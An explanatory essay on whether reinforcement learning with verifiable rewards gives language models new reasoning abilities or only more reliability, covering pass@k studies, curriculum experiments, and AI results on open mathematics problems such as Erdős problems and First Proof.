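In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a solution by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code to see whether it passes its tests. Developers use such checks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and each correct one earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. Training then makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. A correct solution earns the reward even if no person would have thought of it.

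But the model has to find a correct solution before training can reinforce it. In a common version of the method, each solution's effect on training depends on

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the spread of rewards in the group.

If every solution in the group fails, each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would learn nothing from about 99% of its groups of eight attempts.

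Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a dispute about whether this training adds new abilities. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the chance of success on each try is p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This example with two invented problems shows how a model can get better at one try and worse at many:

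| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per try on problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Chance per try on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models were ahead on the first try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. The team concluded that the training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did add new abilities.

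### New ability or more reliability?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. When the team counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained model beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024.

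Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the base models' reasoning by hand. In one set of 25 hard problems that a base model had solved, its reasoning was correct at least once on 24. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test. The Wen team relied mainly on another AI model to judge the reasoning, and that model could have made mistakes.

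Most later comparisons have found few new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 tries. Longer training did, however, modestly improve reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a larger model's first-try score by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its score with 64 tries from 66.7% to 63.3%.

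In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from. Some of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit, and much of the rest came from answering correctly more often. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 points on any test. Yang initially found 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, but only about five of those successes held up when Yang checked them.

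Other experiments show that training can add abilities under the right conditions. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built very small models and controlled everything the models learned. In pre-training, the models saw arithmetic problems with two to ten steps. Further training on problems of that length made the models more reliable but didn't let them solve any additional ones, even with 128 tries. Training on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, let them solve more of the longer problems, including some with 15 to 20 steps.

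Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, attributes the conflicting results to differences in what the base model can already do. If the model can sometimes solve the whole problem, training makes success more reliable. If it has all the necessary skills but can't combine them, training may teach it to combine them, but only if it happens to produce a complete solution. In Qu's experiments, models that had mastered every separate skill still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution. A few worked examples combining the skills were enough for these models to start improving.

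Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a similar remedy on ordinary mathematics problems. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then trained it by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 tries than their base models did, while ordinary training slightly lowered that score. But a model that is already better than everyone at a subject would have no such teacher, so it would have to improve by training on problems it can already solve occasionally.

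These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many used much smaller ones. AI companies train far larger models for longer, so the results may not apply to the best systems.

Even if training adds only reliability, the model is limited to the base model's range, which isn't the same as the human range. In a thousand attempts, a base model may produce one that combines ideas no person has put together. Reliability can also determine whether a model can complete a long task in practice. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 200 steps without a mistake about once in 28,500 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will succeed in 82% of attempts.

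### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematics is a good test of the imitation argument, because a model can't copy a solution that nobody has written. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969, and anyone can check the result with algebra. AlphaEvolve uses language models to generate changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best.

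In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists those problems, pointed out that the model had only found existing solutions that he hadn't known about. The executive deleted the post.

A stronger case followed in January 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced an argument for Erdős problem 728. A system from the company Harmonic turned the argument into a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check rules out gaps in the proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Erdős's wording was ambiguous, so mathematicians had to agree on what he had meant. The solution was new, but they also found earlier proofs of similar results by similar methods, so it didn't require a new kind of mathematics.

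In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set a different test, First Proof. They published ten questions from their own research and temporarily kept their proofs secret. OpenAI released its model's attempts and said that six were probably right, then lowered the number to five after outside mathematicians examined them. Its staff had picked the best of several attempts for some questions, so the model hadn't worked entirely alone. The mathematicians had already solved the problems, but the model couldn't have learned their solutions from published text.

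So AI had gone beyond copying known answers by early 2026, though these results don't show that it had passed the best mathematicians. The mathematician Terence Tao estimated at the time that AI tools succeeded on only one or two in a hundred of the open Erdős problems that people tried them on, a much lower rate than a list of successes alone would suggest.

The amount of computing matters too, but companies seldom say how much they used for a proof. DeepMind did report that AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of suggestions from language models, compared with millions for its 2023 predecessor, FunSearch. Suppose a model finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts and each attempt costs $1. The proof will cost about $10,000 on average, which may be a bargain if a computer can check the attempts. If it can't, a mathematician will have to read thousands of wrong proofs to find the right one.

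### Where answers are slow to check

In many fields nobody can check an answer so easily. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on automatic checks a bottleneck and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead of its answer. That could help where no answer key exists, but a well-organised argument can still have a false conclusion.

Training on checkable problems may also help with other subjects. All 20 trained models in Yang's study had learned mainly from mathematics. Sixteen started from models that usually finished within the length limit, and all 16 became more reliable on physics problems, by an average of about three percentage points. But physics problems have definite answers and use much of the same algebra, so this improvement is only weak evidence that the training would improve a model's judgement in politics or management.

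Faster thinking helps less when an answer can be checked but the check takes years. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games against itself every second. At that rate, it could have played about three billion games in the five years that a drug trial might last. A simulation of the human body would give faster answers, but a model trained on it would also learn the simulation's mistakes.

Running many copies of a model at once can partly make up for slow checks. *Limits to Learning* points out that groups gather experience far more effectively than individuals, and a company could pool the results from millions of copies. If the copies tried different ways of explaining fractions to children, the company could find out within days which worked best. But more copies wouldn't shorten a drug trial.
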